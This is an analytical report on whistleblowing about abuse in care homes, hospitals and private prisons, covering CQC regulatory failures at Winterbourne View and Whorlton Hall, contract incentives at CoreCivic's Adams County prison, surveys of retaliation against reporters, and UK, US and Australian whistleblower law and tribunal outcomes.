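The CQC's chair, Jo Williams, said in 2012 that whistleblower contacts had risen from about 50 a month to more than 500. Such a rapid rise probably reflects publicity and an easier way to report, rather than a tenfold increase in abuse. In November 2011 the CQC had major concerns about 407 providers, and the National Audit Office found that whistleblowers had prompted a considerable number of these concerns. The volume has kept growing, reaching nearly 1,800 cases a month in the year to March 2025.

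The CQC and Flynn disagreed about whether the regulator could have spotted the abuse without Bryan. The CQC's internal review concluded that nothing in the incidents reported to it would have changed its regulatory decisions. Flynn counted 40 safeguarding alerts to the council, 29 police contacts and 78 visits by patients to emergency departments in just over three years. She criticised the agencies for handling these one at a time.

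Both could be right, because no agency held all of this information and the hospital did not report everything. For example, when a support worker locked a patient between two doors in June 2010, the hospital told neither the council nor the CQC. A regulator that depends on a provider's own notifications therefore needs staff reports most when the provider is hiding things. The CQC's *Our role in Winterbourne View and the changes we will make* promises better analysis of safeguarding alerts to spot trends. This would help when information is spread across agencies, but not when nobody records an incident.

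### Whorlton Hall

Whorlton Hall was a 17-bed private hospital in County Durham for much the same group of patients as Winterbourne View. In 2015, four years after Winterbourne View closed, a CQC team led by Barry Stanley-Wilkinson inspected it. His draft report rated the hospital "requires improvement", but the CQC never published it. Nine months later the CQC published a new report that rated the hospital "good", according to the Teesdale Mercury's *Failings at Whorlton Hall were kept secret, say MPs*.

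Stanley-Wilkinson complained inside the CQC, warning that "something serious could happen" and bring scrutiny on the regulator. In May 2019 *Panorama* broadcast undercover footage that appeared to show staff mistreating patients at Whorlton Hall. The hospital closed, and police later arrested ten workers (BBC News' *Whorlton Hall abuse*). Stanley-Wilkinson, who had by then left the CQC, emailed its chief executive that May about the concerns he had raised in 2015 (Brentwood Live's *Care watchdog admits it was wrong to suppress report*). The CQC released the 2015 findings only after a parliamentary committee asked for them.

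The CQC commissioned two independent reviews. David Noble examined the unpublished report and concluded that the CQC was wrong not to publish it and had missed an opportunity to record a poorly performing hospital (quoted in Patient Safety Learning's *Whorlton Hall*). But he also found that there was no evidence in 2015 that staff were abusing patients, as the CQC notes in its response.

This second finding limits what publication could have achieved. A "requires improvement" rating might have made NHS buyers more careful and led inspectors to return and ask more searching questions. It would not have exposed abuse that the inspectors had not seen, or that had not yet begun. Stanley-Wilkinson's view that the CQC missed a chance to prevent the abuse is plausible, but Noble's findings don't prove it.

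The two hospitals exposed different weaknesses in the regulator. At Winterbourne View the CQC ignored a provider's employee, and its new whistleblowing team was a sensible response. At Whorlton Hall the warning came from one of the CQC's own inspectors. The CQC had become better at receiving warnings from outside but had not made sure it would act on those from its own inspectors. Noble's seven recommendations, all of which the CQC accepted, covered its internal whistleblowing process, the safekeeping of inspection notes, quality checks on reports and the way it investigates complaints from providers.

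In the second review, published in March 2020, the clinical psychologist Glynis Murphy examined how inspectors could have detected the abuse. She suggested interviewing patients and families in depth, using CCTV, and interviewing short-term staff who had since left, according to the Challenging Behaviour Foundation's *CQC Releases Independent Review into Whorlton Hall by Prof. Glynis Murphy*. These suggestions concerned whom inspectors spoke to and what they looked at, whereas the reforms after 2011 had mainly increased how often they visited.

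Her point about former staff also fits Winterbourne View, where Bryan stayed for about three months and Fox for roughly as long. Järvinen and colleagues describe how newcomers may question bad practice at first, then come to accept it because everyone around them does. People who leave quickly may therefore be the best witnesses for a regulator, and an inspector who interviews only the staff on duty will miss them.

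### The promise to stop using such hospitals

As well as wanting better inspection, Flynn argued that hospitals of this kind should not exist and that the NHS urgently needed to stop buying places in them. The Department of Health's final report on Winterbourne View, in December 2012, said that hospitals were admitting too many people unnecessarily and keeping them too long. It said "This must stop", in a passage reproduced in Gloucestershire Health and Care NHS Foundation Trust's *Winterbourne View*.

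The scandal had not ended the practice of placing people in such hospitals. In May 2019, Whorlton Hall was still treating patients from the same group, and people placed in such hospitals remained exposed to similar abuse. One hospital doesn't show how far the overall number of patients had fallen.

The two faults the department named also need different remedies. The number of people in hospital depends on how many arrive and how long they stay. If 50 people a month enter and stay for 20 months on average, hospitals hold about 1,000 people, and that total stays the same if admissions halve but the average stay doubles. A government could discharge hundreds of long-stay patients and see little change in the total if new patients kept arriving.

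Parents in the 12 families Flynn interviewed had struggled to get professional help until a crisis came, when hospital was almost the only option. This suggests that unless councils and the NHS provide support at home earlier, closing one hospital mostly creates demand for another. A fall in the total number of patients would also be a poor measure of success if former patients had moved to locked units that officials counted in a different category.

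### Mid Staffordshire and the speaking-up guardians

Public NHS hospitals have ignored their staff, as did the privately owned Winterbourne View and Whorlton Hall, so the profit motive alone does not explain why staff reports are ignored. The best-known NHS example is the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust, whose failings led to a public inquiry under Robert Francis that reported in 2013. His later review of reporting across the NHS, published in 2015, criticised a culture that "deters staff from raising serious and sensitive concerns" (quoted in *Whistleblowing over patient safety and care quality*, Blenkinsopp, Snowden and colleagues, 2019).

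NHS trusts have since appointed Freedom to Speak Up guardians, whom staff can approach if they don't trust the usual route through their managers. A report to a guardian is still an internal disclosure. The guardian can take it to senior managers but, unlike the CQC, can't close a ward.

Three of the studies that Järvinen and colleagues reviewed focus on guardians. The largest, from 2022, drew on interviews with 87 guardians, six case studies with a further 109 interviews, and 240 hours of observation. Another, by Martin and colleagues, interviewed 51 people, including guardians, NHS leaders and policymakers, and found that channels for raising concerns had often become complicated and poorly coordinated, and differed from one organisation to the next. The third was a focus group of eight people. Interviews and observation can show whether staff know about a guardian, trust her and feel that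 she helped, but not whether fewer patients came to harm after an NHS trust appointed one.

The NHS staff survey has a similar limit. Blenkinsopp and colleagues cite a 2016 study which found that staff were more willing to report errors, and more confident that the hospital would act, where boards rated themselves as more competent in certain areas. Good boards may create that confidence, or well-run hospitals may have both good boards and confident staff. The answers are still worth collecting because staff often cite a lack of response as their reason for keeping quiet. But what staff say they would do is a weak guide to the care patients receive, as the implausible survey answers from Brook House in 2019 showed.

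### Does care improve after a report?

Researchers studying healthcare whistleblowing have mostly not examined what changed after staff reported abuse. Blenkinsopp and colleagues reviewed 55 empirical studies and sorted them by stage: noticing a problem, deciding whether to report it, reporting it, the organisation's response, and the whistleblower's view of that response. Most of the research concerned the decision to report. Nurses and student nurses made up more than 80 percent of the participants, and most of the studies took place in hospitals. The reviewers concluded that researchers had paid too little attention to how organisations respond, although the response determines whether anyone fixes the problem. They also found no good evidence on how often reports meet with retaliation or get a positive response.

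Järvinen and colleagues reviewed studies of organisations' arrangements for handling reports, and updated their search in January 2026. They included 14 studies, eight of them from the UK. Ten were qualitative, two were surveys taken at one point in time, and two combined both methods. None was a randomised trial or a quasi-experiment (a study that compares similar groups without assigning them at random), and none resembles Leder-Luis's work on Medicare billing.

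The studies help to explain why reports fail. In several, staff said managers disregarded their concerns. One study of three academic hospitals found that formal channels could discourage people with a vague but serious worry, because they first had to turn it into something that would stand up as a legal document. In another, colleagues regarded some senior doctors who brought in a lot of revenue as "untouchable". In an Italian study, health organisations linked whistleblowing to quality and safety in their stated aims but did not use it to improve the service.

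Dixon-Woods and colleagues came closer to an evaluation. They followed an academic medical organisation that introduced new measures against disruptive behaviour. Their material included 382 reports and 55 in-depth reviews, for which investigators interviewed more than 400 people. That is substantial follow-up, but these counts measure what the organisation did with complaints, not whether patients were safer.

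The evidence is thinnest for care homes. Only one of the 14 studies, by Jones and Kelly, was mainly about the care of older people. They interviewed nurses, managers, care assistants, students and regulators, and described how long-serving staff could pass on workplace norms that discouraged others from raising concerns. A new care assistant in such a home can report to the CQC, which receives far more reports than it did in 2010. Neither review contains a study that followed homes after a report to see whether residents were treated better.

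## Why do contracted operators return to the reported practice?

A contracted operator may stop a practice while investigators are watching and still have good reason to resume it later. The practice may save money, the public body that pays for the service may prefer not to look closely, and staff may be under the same pressures as before. The clearest documented relapse involved understaffing at a private prison in Mississippi, not violence by staff. Much of the explanation for a return to abuse is therefore theoretical.

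### What a contract leaves out

The standard economic account comes from Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), which compares a prison run by a private contractor with one run by a public manager. A contract can fix a price and a basic service, such as the number of meals a day, but it cannot describe everything that makes a prison decent, such as how patiently a guard treats a man who refuses to leave his cell. Whoever runs the prison can put effort into cutting costs, which usually lowers quality, or into improving quality, which usually raises costs.

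A private contractor controls the prison, so it can cut costs without the government's approval and keep the whole saving. To get paid for an improvement, it has to negotiate with the government, and under the model's assumptions they split the gain equally. A public manager needs approval for either kind of change from the government, which weighs the harm from a cost cut. The manager gets at most half of the net gain, and less if the government could carry out the idea with someone else in charge.

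Suppose a contractor could save £500,000 by replacing experienced guards with cheaper ones. The change would do £480,000 worth of harm to detainees and take £30,000 worth of the manager's effort. The contractor would gain £470,000, but society would lose £10,000. A public manager would receive at most half of the £20,000 difference between the savings and the harm, which isn't worth the effort.

In the model, e is the effort put into cutting costs, c(e) is the saving and b(e) is the loss of quality. Society does best where c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, so the last pound of effort saves one pound after subtracting the harm it does. The contractor ignores the harm and continues until c′(e) = 1, so it cuts too much. A public manager puts too little effort into both cutting costs and improving quality.

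The result requires that both sides can see the loss of quality but neither can prove it to a court, that the cost cuts do not breach the contract, and that the government and the contractor are partly locked into their relationship. A contractor that cut too much would lose income if customers could judge quality and go elsewhere, but detainees cannot choose another centre.

Hart and colleagues predict that private provision is always cheaper but may be better or worse in quality. Public provision is clearly better when the harm from cutting costs is almost as large as the saving, and either quality can't be improved much or public managers have strong enough incentives to improve it. They think prisons nearly fit this case. They argue most firmly against private maximum-security prisons, where guards often prevent violence by threatening force and a contract cannot spell out when force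 is justified.

Prison contracts do leave such gaps. Many rely on the standards of the American Correctional Association (ACA), which usually require a prison to have written rules without specifying what the rules should contain. Hart and colleagues describe a 1990 contract in Tennessee that allowed guards to use non-deadly force to enforce the prison's regulations and orders, and call this "a weak restriction indeed".

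The evidence on results is thin. Over 15 months, one private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two public prisons reported 21 and 51. The private prison also reported 30 uses of force, compared with 4 and 6 at the public prisons. The state played down these differences because the prisons may have recorded incidents differently.

### When breaking the contract pays

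The model covers only cuts that the contract permits. Leaving required posts vacant breaches the contract, so the operator has to consider whether it will be caught. For example, the vacancies might save £1.2 million a year, while the penalty would be £2 million.

| Chance of detection in a year | Expected penalty | Net gain from leaving posts vacant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (normal monitoring) | £0.2 million | £1.0 million |
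| 60% | £1.2 million | zero |
| 80% (after a disclosure) | £1.6 million | –£0.4 million |

An operator that cares only about money fills the posts after a disclosure, then leaves them vacant again once the chance of detection falls below 60 percent. If the chance of detection were 10 percent, only a penalty above £12 million would deter it.

Losing the contract could be that penalty. If detection also cost the operator £15 million in future profits, its expected loss at a 10 percent chance would be £1.7 million, which is more than it saves. But if the paying body ended the contract after only one detection in ten, the expected loss would drop to £350,000 and leaving posts vacant would be profitable again. A harsh termination clause therefore deters little if the operator doubts that the paying body will use it.

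Some penalties are too small to work even when detection is certain. The US Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) oversees the Federal Bureau of Prisons (BOP), which has paid private companies to hold some of its inmates. DOJ OIG's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons’ Monitoring of Contract Prisons* (2016) recounts a concern the office raised in 2015, that the contractor at the Reeves County prison in Texas spent less by accepting payment deductions for unfilled medical posts than it would have spent on adequate staffing. To reduce costs, the BOP had also set no minimum staffing level at Reeves for the first two years of the contract. It introduced a minimum for guards after a riot in 2009.

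### Adams County after the riot

CoreCivic, then called Corrections Corporation of America, ran the Adams County prison in Mississippi for the Federal Bureau of Prisons (BOP). A riot there in May 2012 left one officer dead and about 20 people injured. The BOP's review found that the prison had too few staff and that they had too little experience. Although the review followed a riot, it gave the company and the BOP the same kind of warning as a worker's report would.

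DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Prisons’ Contract with CoreCivic, Inc* (2016) found that guard staffing was even lower than at the time of the riot in 19 of the 38 months that followed it. CoreCivic's reports to the BOP showed better staffing than before the riot in 36 of those months. CoreCivic counted everyone on the payroll, whatever hours they worked, and included recruits who spent their first full month in training. DOJ OIG used attendance records to calculate the hours staff spent on the job.

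The contract was vague about how to measure staffing, and both CoreCivic and the BOP read it as allowing headcounts, so CoreCivic could produce these figures without lying. If the contract had clearly required a count of hours, the BOP could have deducted a further $1.9 million between July 2011 and July 2015.

### Why the paying body may look away

The BOP stood to gain $1.9 million from a stricter reading of its contract, but it defended the looser one. It argued that DOJ OIG should lower the staffing range it treated as acceptable, because the staffing plan included spare officers to cover leave and training. DOJ OIG replied that the 90 percent minimum already allowed for absences. By the BOP's standard, staffing at the time of the riot would have been adequate, although the BOP's own review had called the shortages a "systemic problem".

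Officials may let operators return to the reported practice out of embarrassment, because proving that an operator has broken its contract for years also shows that their own department failed to notice. But managers at the Federal Bureau of Prisons may have sincerely believed, as they told the auditors, that the private prison company CoreCivic should decide how to deploy its staff.

The BOP also had few alternatives. Three companies ran all 14 of its contract prisons, and its own prisons were 20 percent over capacity in December 2015. CoreCivic owned the Adams County buildings, which had cost about $128 million. To end the contract, the BOP would have had to find places for roughly 2,300 people in its own crowded prisons or in those of the same three companies.

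Contract managers also depend on the operator for information. The BOP made contractors responsible for their own quality control and kept two monitors at each prison. One monitor told DOJ OIG that if the contractor said it had found and corrected a fault, he would take the contractor's word as "gospel". The monitors' monthly checklist had seven items on health services, such as whether staff had fingerprinted inmates who died, but none on whether inmates received basic care. One prison passed every health item during eight months when it had no full-time doctor. The BOP's annual inspection then found 11 deficiencies in its health services, six of them repeated from the previous year.

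An operator can make the body that pays it even more dependent on it by controlling whom that body's officials hear from. In the 1990s the company ESMOR ran an immigration detention centre in New Jersey for the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS). Hart and colleagues report that ESMOR told its guards not to share information with INS officials on the site, and encouraged the INS to reassign an officer who had complained about the centre. Detainees rioted in June 1995, some months after that complaint. The guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The INS later found that the centre had been seriously understaffed, that guards had been implicated in physically abusing detainees, and that ESMOR had broken its contract on training. The INS had not done all it could to enforce that contract.

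### How abuse becomes routine

Suppose an officer working alone has to get 60 men back into their cells. When one refuses, she grabs his arm because the others are waiting, though with a colleague there she could spend ten minutes persuading him. It works and nobody objects, so she does it sooner the next day. A recruit who joins that week learns that this is how officers clear a wing. Each step is small, so there may be no moment at which a decent officer clearly ought to refuse to go along.

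Loyalty among officers then keeps the practice going. Officers rely on each other for help when someone attacks them, so an officer who reports a colleague risks their own safety as well as their friendships at work, as Owen Syred found at Brook House.

Adams County shows how low pay can sustain these conditions. CoreCivic paid new officers $12.60 an hour, while the BOP paid $18.69 in its own prisons, with the chance to reach $26.91. CoreCivic's officers earned the legal minimum for the job throughout their careers. Each month 3.65 percent of them left, compared with 0.21 to 2 percent at five similar public prisons. By May 2016, 48 percent of the prison's employees had worked there for a year or less. Of the seven security staff DOJ OIG interviewed, five were worried about low staffing, and two of those five feared for their own safety.

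The audit cites a 2005 BOP analysis that linked each additional inmate per guard to an increase of 4.5 serious assaults a year for every 5,000 inmates. Fear of assault could make guards quicker to use force, though the audit doesn't show that these shortages led guards to abuse inmates.

If an operator dismisses the worst officers on an understaffed wing, the shortage gets worse until replacements arrive, and the replacements then learn the job from the people who remain. Dismissal can still help if it convinces other officers that managers will no longer protect them, but it does not change the pay, the rota or the number of inmates. High turnover also removes experienced officers who could teach recruits to calm a dispute without force. Supervisors who tolerated the abuse may stay on, as some did at Brook House.

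### Policies that don't change the work

An organisation can adopt a new policy and carry on as before, which sociologists call decoupling. The ACA's standards make this easier by rewarding prisons for having written policies. Decoupling can happen even when managers act in good faith, for example when head office writes a rule for a site that lacks the staff to follow it.

In its review of the Adams County riot, the BOP blamed a lack of Spanish-speaking staff, among other things. Most of the inmates were Mexican, and officers had missed warnings of trouble. The review recommended a minimum number of bilingual staff. Three years after the riot, the BOP changed the contract to require that 5 percent of staff, about 18 people, speak Spanish, but it set no deadline and did not define how well they had to speak it. In July 2015 the prison's head of security counted four Spanish speakers among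 367 staff. In February 2016 the prison had three fluent speakers. CoreCivic said that 11 others could get by in Spanish, and it had hired an instructor, but its job advertisements that January included no preference for bilingual applicants.

Inspectors can test whether a policy exists only on paper by checking things that would have to change if staff followed it. A rule that two officers must attend every cell removal should change the rota. A new limit on restraint should change what cameras record, as well as what officers write on their forms. Inspectors can also ask night staff to describe the last time they followed the rule, which is harder than reciting it.

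The best test of staffing is to compare the number of people on the payroll with the hours they work. Suppose a contract requires the equivalent of at least 90 full-time officers, and the payroll lists 94 people. If six are still in training and ten of the others work half-time, the prison has the equivalent of only 83. At Adams County, the headcount met the 90 percent minimum in all 21 months from July 2013 to March 2015, but when DOJ OIG counted hours, the prison met it in only three of those months.

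### Would public operators do better?

Supporters of contracting can reply that a government can threaten, change or end a contract faster than it can reform its own staff. The D. Ray James prison in Georgia, run by the GEO Group, gives some support to this. Inmates there assaulted staff 114 times in fiscal 2012. That autumn the BOP formally warned that it might end the contract, and the company replaced some personnel. In fiscal 2014 the prison recorded one assault on staff. Changes in recording, or the end of an unusually bad year, may explain part of the fall, but the BOP official in charge of the contract also thought the prison's performance had noticeably improved.

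Changing the wording of a contract can also work quickly. DOJ OIG found that two of the three contract prisons it visited kept new arrivals in isolation units for about three weeks because the ordinary units were full. The BOP and the companies had thought the contracts let them count isolation beds as ordinary ones. After DOJ OIG told the BOP's director, the BOP moved these inmates out and amended five contracts. It later said that the practice had stopped, though this was the BOP's account of its own contractors.

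The threat to end contracts can also disappear quickly. In August 2016 the Justice Department told the BOP to phase out private prisons. The next attorney general, Jeff Sessions, withdrew the instruction in February 2017 (Reason Foundation, *Examining the Inspector General’s Report on Private Prisons*), so an operator that expected the reversal had to wait only six months.

Public operators have reasons to neglect or hide abuse too. Their managers do not profit from a vacant post, but they have budgets to meet and careers to protect. The failings at Mid Staffordshire happened in a public hospital. Another inspector general's report from 2016 found that public federal prisons lacked medical staff too, which limited inmates' access to care, according to Reason's *Inspector General Report Finds More Violence in Privately Run Federal Prisons*.

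DOJ OIG's 2016 review is the most detailed comparison here. It used data from fiscal 2011 to 2014 to compare the 14 contract prisons with 14 public ones of similar size, location and security level. The contract prisons did worse in six of eight categories. But the review covers ordinary incident rates, so it cannot show which kind of operator is more likely to return to a practice after it has been reported.

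| Average per 10,000 inmates | Contract prisons | Public prisons |
|---|---|---|
| Assaults between inmates, per month | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Assaults by inmates on staff, per month | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Inmates' grievances about staff, per month | 12.9 | 6.2 |
| All grievances, per month | 72.6 | 121.5 |
| Allegations of sexual misconduct by staff, per year | 9 | 15 |

Staff in the contract prisons also used force 17 percent more often. These prisons cost about 8 percent less per inmate, as expected under the model. However, DOJ OIG warned against concluding that they were cheaper overall, because they held different inmates and offered different programmes.

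On the measures closest to abuse by staff, contract prisons had more grievances about staff and more recorded uses of force, but fewer allegations of sexual misconduct. Each of these figures could reflect how willing people were to report as well as how staff behaved. One prison, D. Ray James, accounted for 29 percent of the assaults on staff in contract prisons. Leaving out its assaults but still counting its inmates would lower the contract prisons' rate to about 3.0 a month, still nearly twice the rate in public prisons.

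The inmates were also very different. Mexican citizens made up 72 percent of inmates in the private prisons, while foreign citizens of any nationality made up about 12 percent in the public prisons. GEO Group called the review "an apples to oranges comparison", and CoreCivic blamed its inmates for the higher rates of violence. Both companies had contracts to protect, but DOJ OIG acknowledged that it could not measure how much the difference in inmates mattered. It recommended that the BOP find out why the private prisons had more incidents.

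## How often are reporters punished, and what does that do to later reporting?

Whether staff report abuse depends partly on what happened to the last colleague who did. Estimates of how many whistleblowers suffer for reporting range from about a third to nearly all, mainly because researchers counted different people and different kinds of harm.

### Surveys, known cases and legal claims

The most useful figures come from *Clean as a whistle* (Brown, 2019), which built on the Australian project that supplied Annakin's data. Brown's team surveyed 17,778 people in 46 public, private and not-for-profit organisations in Australia and New Zealand. Of the 5,055 who had reported wrongdoing, 42 percent said managers or colleagues had treated them badly for it. The team also asked 3,604 managers and governance staff, such as auditors and compliance officers, about the most serious case they knew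 of that someone else had reported. They described bad treatment in 34 percent of these cases. The two groups were describing different cases, so the eight-point gap doesn't measure how far they disagreed.

In the same survey, about 82 percent of reporters suffered some ill effect, but this includes stress caused by the wrongdoing itself or by the reporting process. About 49 percent suffered at least one formal repercussion, such as dismissal or demotion. A "retaliation rate" quoted from this study could therefore be 34, 42, 49 or 82 percent, depending on which effects are counted.

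Brown thinks the sample was probably unrepresentative, because most of the organisations that took part already had a strong interest in handling reports well. That would make the rates too low. The rates could also be too high, because the survey asked about the most serious wrongdoing each person had seen, and people who report serious matters may fare worse than those who report minor ones.

For *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, Kenny, Fotaki and Bushnell surveyed a much narrower group, 92 people who had all left their role because of a disclosure. They found them through advocacy groups and personal contacts. Two-thirds of those who gave details of their income were earning less than before, and the average cost per person was £216,987. These figures show how severe the harm can be but not how common it is, because the survey excluded anyone who had kept their role.

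Famous cases, such as those of Brook Jackson and Dawn Wooten, have a similar problem, because the punishment is often part of what makes them news. Suppose that employers mistreat 420 of every 1,000 whistleblowers, and that one in ten of those 420 contacts a journalist or an advocacy group, compared with one in 100 of the other 580. The journalist or group would hear from 42 people who had been mistreated and about six who had not, and might conclude that employers mistreat 88 percent of whistleblowers.

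Legal claims come from a third group, people who believe their employer retaliated and are prepared to fight it. In the 2023 fiscal year, the US Labor Department upheld 23 of the 3,649 retaliation complaints it closed, according to OSHA, its workplace safety agency. This 0.6 percent reflects only one of the ways a complaint can end, so it is not an estimate of how many whistleblowers suffer retaliation.

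### Serious harm without a remedy

In the survey, managers also treated reporters worse when the alleged wrongdoer was more senior. Reporters did badly, too, when they combined a personal grievance with a matter of public interest, for example if a care assistant complained that a supervisor hit residents and had bullied her. Managers and governance staff described bad treatment in 54 percent of these cases. According to the reporters, but not the managers, people were safer when several colleagues reported the same thing.

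Reporters rated their treatment by management more highly when someone had assessed the risk of reprisals as soon as the report arrived. On a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), the average rating was 3.8 with an immediate assessment, 2.8 if the assessment came only after trouble had started, and 2.5 if there was none. Well-run organisations are probably more likely to make early assessments, so the difference may overstate what an assessment achieves. Only 8 percent of reporters knew of any assessment in their case.

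Brown and Jane Olsen later analysed more than 1,300 whistleblowing cases from 33 organisations, 29 of them in the public sector. Griffith University, where both worked on the project, reports that more than half of the public-interest whistleblowers who suffered serious repercussions received no remedy. Only 6 percent received any compensation. The figure was 8 percent among those who had lost their jobs, and 4 percent among those whose superiors agreed they had suffered serious harassment, intimidation or harm.

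The organisations' own managers and governance staff had judged that these whistleblowers were correct and deserved support, so the finding about remedies does not rest on mistaken or exaggerated complaints.

### What a worker has to prove

In most legal systems, a worker claiming retaliation must have made a disclosure that the law protects, must have suffered some harm, and must show that the disclosure caused it. The employer can then answer that it had another reason and would have done the same without the disclosure.

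Wooten's allegations show what each part might involve. Her concerns about medical care at Irwin would be the disclosure, and the loss of her shifts would be the harm. To show the link, she could rely on the timing and on her claim that LaSalle kept advertising for nurses while it gave her no work. LaSalle could try to show that it would have cut her hours anyway, perhaps because ICE was emptying the centre.

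The first part excludes many British claims, according to Halborns, a firm that advises employers. The report must be a "qualifying disclosure", which means it must pass the same test of wrongdoing and public interest that the CQC applies. "My manager treats me unfairly" usually fails this test, but "My manager tells us to skip the night checks on residents" would probably pass.

It is often hardest to prove that the report caused the punishment, because the employer holds most of the evidence about its own motives. Legislators can make this easier by shifting some of the burden of proof to the employer. Under Australian company law since 2019, the worker need only point to evidence suggesting a reasonable possibility of retaliation, and the company must then prove otherwise. Whistleblowers who took part in Grant Thornton's *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework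 in Great Britain* (2025), a study for the UK government, complained that British law leaves too much of the burden on the worker.

Workers can also lose a good claim by missing the deadline. Section 11(c) of the US Occupational Safety and Health Act, which protects workers who report safety hazards, gives them 30 days to complain of retaliation. British workers have had three months to bring most tribunal claims, and the government planned to extend this to six months in October 2026.

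OSHA investigates retaliation complaints under the safety act and 24 other federal laws. *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that represents employers, describes the process. An investigator checks that the complaint meets the minimum requirements, asks the employer for its account and lets the worker reply. The investigator may then interview witnesses, and OSHA sometimes tries to mediate. If the investigator finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated over a safety concern, the Labor Department's lawyers decide whether to sue on behalf of the worker, who can still lose a strong case if they decline it.

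Between 2023 and 2025, OSHA's full-time staff for this work fell from 145 to 114, while the number of complaints it accepted for investigation rose from 3,243 to 3,352. New complaints per employee rose from about 22 to about 29.

### How the claims end

The latest full set of outcomes on OSHA's statistics page is for 2023. For Britain, the barrister Joseph England analysed the outcomes of 1,961 whistleblowing claims in 2020–21, before the current rise in claims (England (2023), in *‘Only 3% of whistleblowing claims are successful at hearing’*).

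| Outcome | US Labor Department, fiscal 2023 | British tribunals, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker won on the merits | 0.6% | 3% |
| Recorded settlement | 24% | 33% |
| Withdrawn, sometimes after a private settlement | 15% | 39% |
| Dismissed, struck out or lost | 59% | 23% |
| Other | 1% | 2% |

Most of the whistleblowers' claims never reached a full hearing. Of those that did, about a quarter succeeded, and England estimates that two-thirds of all the claims ended in some kind of settlement. British commentators often overlook this and quote the 3 percent as if the other 97 percent of whistleblowers lost.

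A settlement is also weak evidence that the employer retaliated. Employers may settle strong claims because they expect to lose, but they may also settle weak ones because they rarely recover their legal costs in Britain even if they win, so a modest payment can be cheaper than a hearing. The cases that reach the tribunal are then mostly those in which the two sides disagree about the strength of the evidence or one of them refuses to compromise.

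More recent British figures look even worse for workers, but they may be incomplete. Halborns reports that none of 519 whistleblowing cases succeeded in the second quarter of 2025–26. At the earlier success rate of 3 percent, about 16 would be expected to succeed, and the probability of none succeeding by chance would be less than one in a million. Either something has changed drastically or some cases are missing from the data. Missing cases are a plausible explanation because, according to the *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), the official breakdown by type of claim covers only individual claims on a new case-management system.

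The delays are better documented. At the end of June 2026, the tribunals had 70,000 individual employment claims open, a record and 51 percent more than a year earlier. They closed 6,100 that quarter, a pace at which clearing the backlog would take nearly three years even with no new claims. Ollivent (2026), in *Employment tribunal claims*, reports from statistics published that June that whistleblowing claims more than doubled in a year, from 2,928 to 6,842. Some workers ask for interim relief, an order that preserves their job or pay until the hearing. Tribunals across the country used to receive about 20 such applications a year in total, and most now receive about 20 each per month.

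### Staff who work for a contractor

A contractor's employee who reports wrongdoing may be punished by the contractor's client as well as by the contractor. The client, the public body that buys the service, may be able to have her removed from the site. Suppose an officer at a detention centre reports a beating, and the client tells the contractor it no longer wants her there. If the contractor has no other site nearby, she has in effect lost her job. Both organisations can deny responsibility, the contractor by saying it was following its client's wishes and the client by saying it never employed her.

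Punishment is also easier to disguise in contract work. A company that lets a six-month contract expire has not dismissed anyone, and companies routinely let contracts expire. A staffing agency can stop offering a worker jobs. To prove retaliation, the worker has to show that the company would otherwise have kept her on, which is difficult if it never promised to.

In the US, 41 U.S.C. 4712 bars federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients from punishing employees who report, among other things, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety or a breach of the law related to the contract. The worker has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. The agency's inspector general investigates, and the worker can later go to court.

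The statute also forbids a contractor to punish a whistleblower at a government official's request, unless the official had the authority to give the instruction and left the contractor no choice. An order to remove someone from a secure site might qualify. The statute protects only reports made to listed recipients, such as members of Congress, inspectors general and the officials who oversee the contract. Journalists are not on the list, so it would not have protected someone who went to them, as Callum Tulley did at Brook House.

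British whistleblowing law protects "workers", which the Employment Rights Act 1996 defines to include employees and many other people who personally do work for someone else, but not consultants who are genuinely in business on their own account. For whistleblowing claims, the Act widens the definition to include agency staff, and it can treat the organisation that largely sets their terms of work as the employer. An agency nurse may therefore have a claim against the hospital where she works. A G4S officer at Brook House could bring a claim against G4S, but would find it much harder to bring one against the Home Office for demanding his removal, because the Home Office bought a service and did not set his terms.

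Participants in Grant Thornton's study criticised the British definitions as narrow and said they leave some people unprotected. Some whistleblowers were also surprised that regulators mostly have no power to deal with retaliation. These views come from people Grant Thornton recruited or from earlier publications, and it warns that its evidence leans towards bad experiences. In November 2025 the minister Kate Dearden partly conceded the point for the government, saying that the framework "may not be operating as effectively as intended", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Disclosure of Information* (2025).

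Australian company law is simpler in this respect, because it protects contractors, unpaid workers and former employees of any company.

### Reports made to save a job

Employers object that some retaliation claims are unfounded, and that some workers report only because they expect to be dismissed. Halborns, which earns its living by defending employers, says that many claims are workplace grievances presented as whistleblowing. It points out that British law gives employees a reason to present them this way, because a whistleblower can claim unfair dismissal from the first day, while other employees normally need two years' service (due to fall to six months in January 2027).

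Brown's survey is some evidence against the objection. Managers and governance staff said whether each reporter already had a dispute with the organisation. These disputes were not a major predictor of bad treatment by managers, though they should have been if most mistreated reporters were poor performers protecting themselves. But the survey covers everyone who reported, and only some of them would ever bring a claim, so tactical claims could still be common in tribunals even if they are rare among reporters.

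A reporter's motive doesn't determine whether the report is accurate. Suppose an officer receives two warnings for lateness, reports in April that colleagues beat a detainee, and loses her job in May. If her employer dismissed her for lateness, her retaliation claim should fail, but the detainee may still have been beaten. A regulator that drops the report because she had something to gain could miss a real beating. Australian legislators accepted this reasoning when they stopped requiring company whistleblowers to act in good faith and instead required them to have reasonable grounds for suspicion.

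### Does a cheaper job loss bring more complaints?

If fear of retaliation keeps people quiet, they should report more when losing a job costs them less. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested this by studying large increases in US unemployment benefits.

Suppose a worker earns $800 a week and would need 26 weeks to find another job. With a weekly unemployment benefit of $350, dismissal would cost her $11,700 in lost income. If the benefit rises to $450, the cost falls to $9,100. If she thinks a report carries a 20 percent risk of dismissal, the expected cost of reporting falls from $2,340 to $1,820. The hazard at her workplace and the law on retaliation have not changed, so a rise in complaints after the benefit increase would suggest that the cost had deterred some people from reporting.

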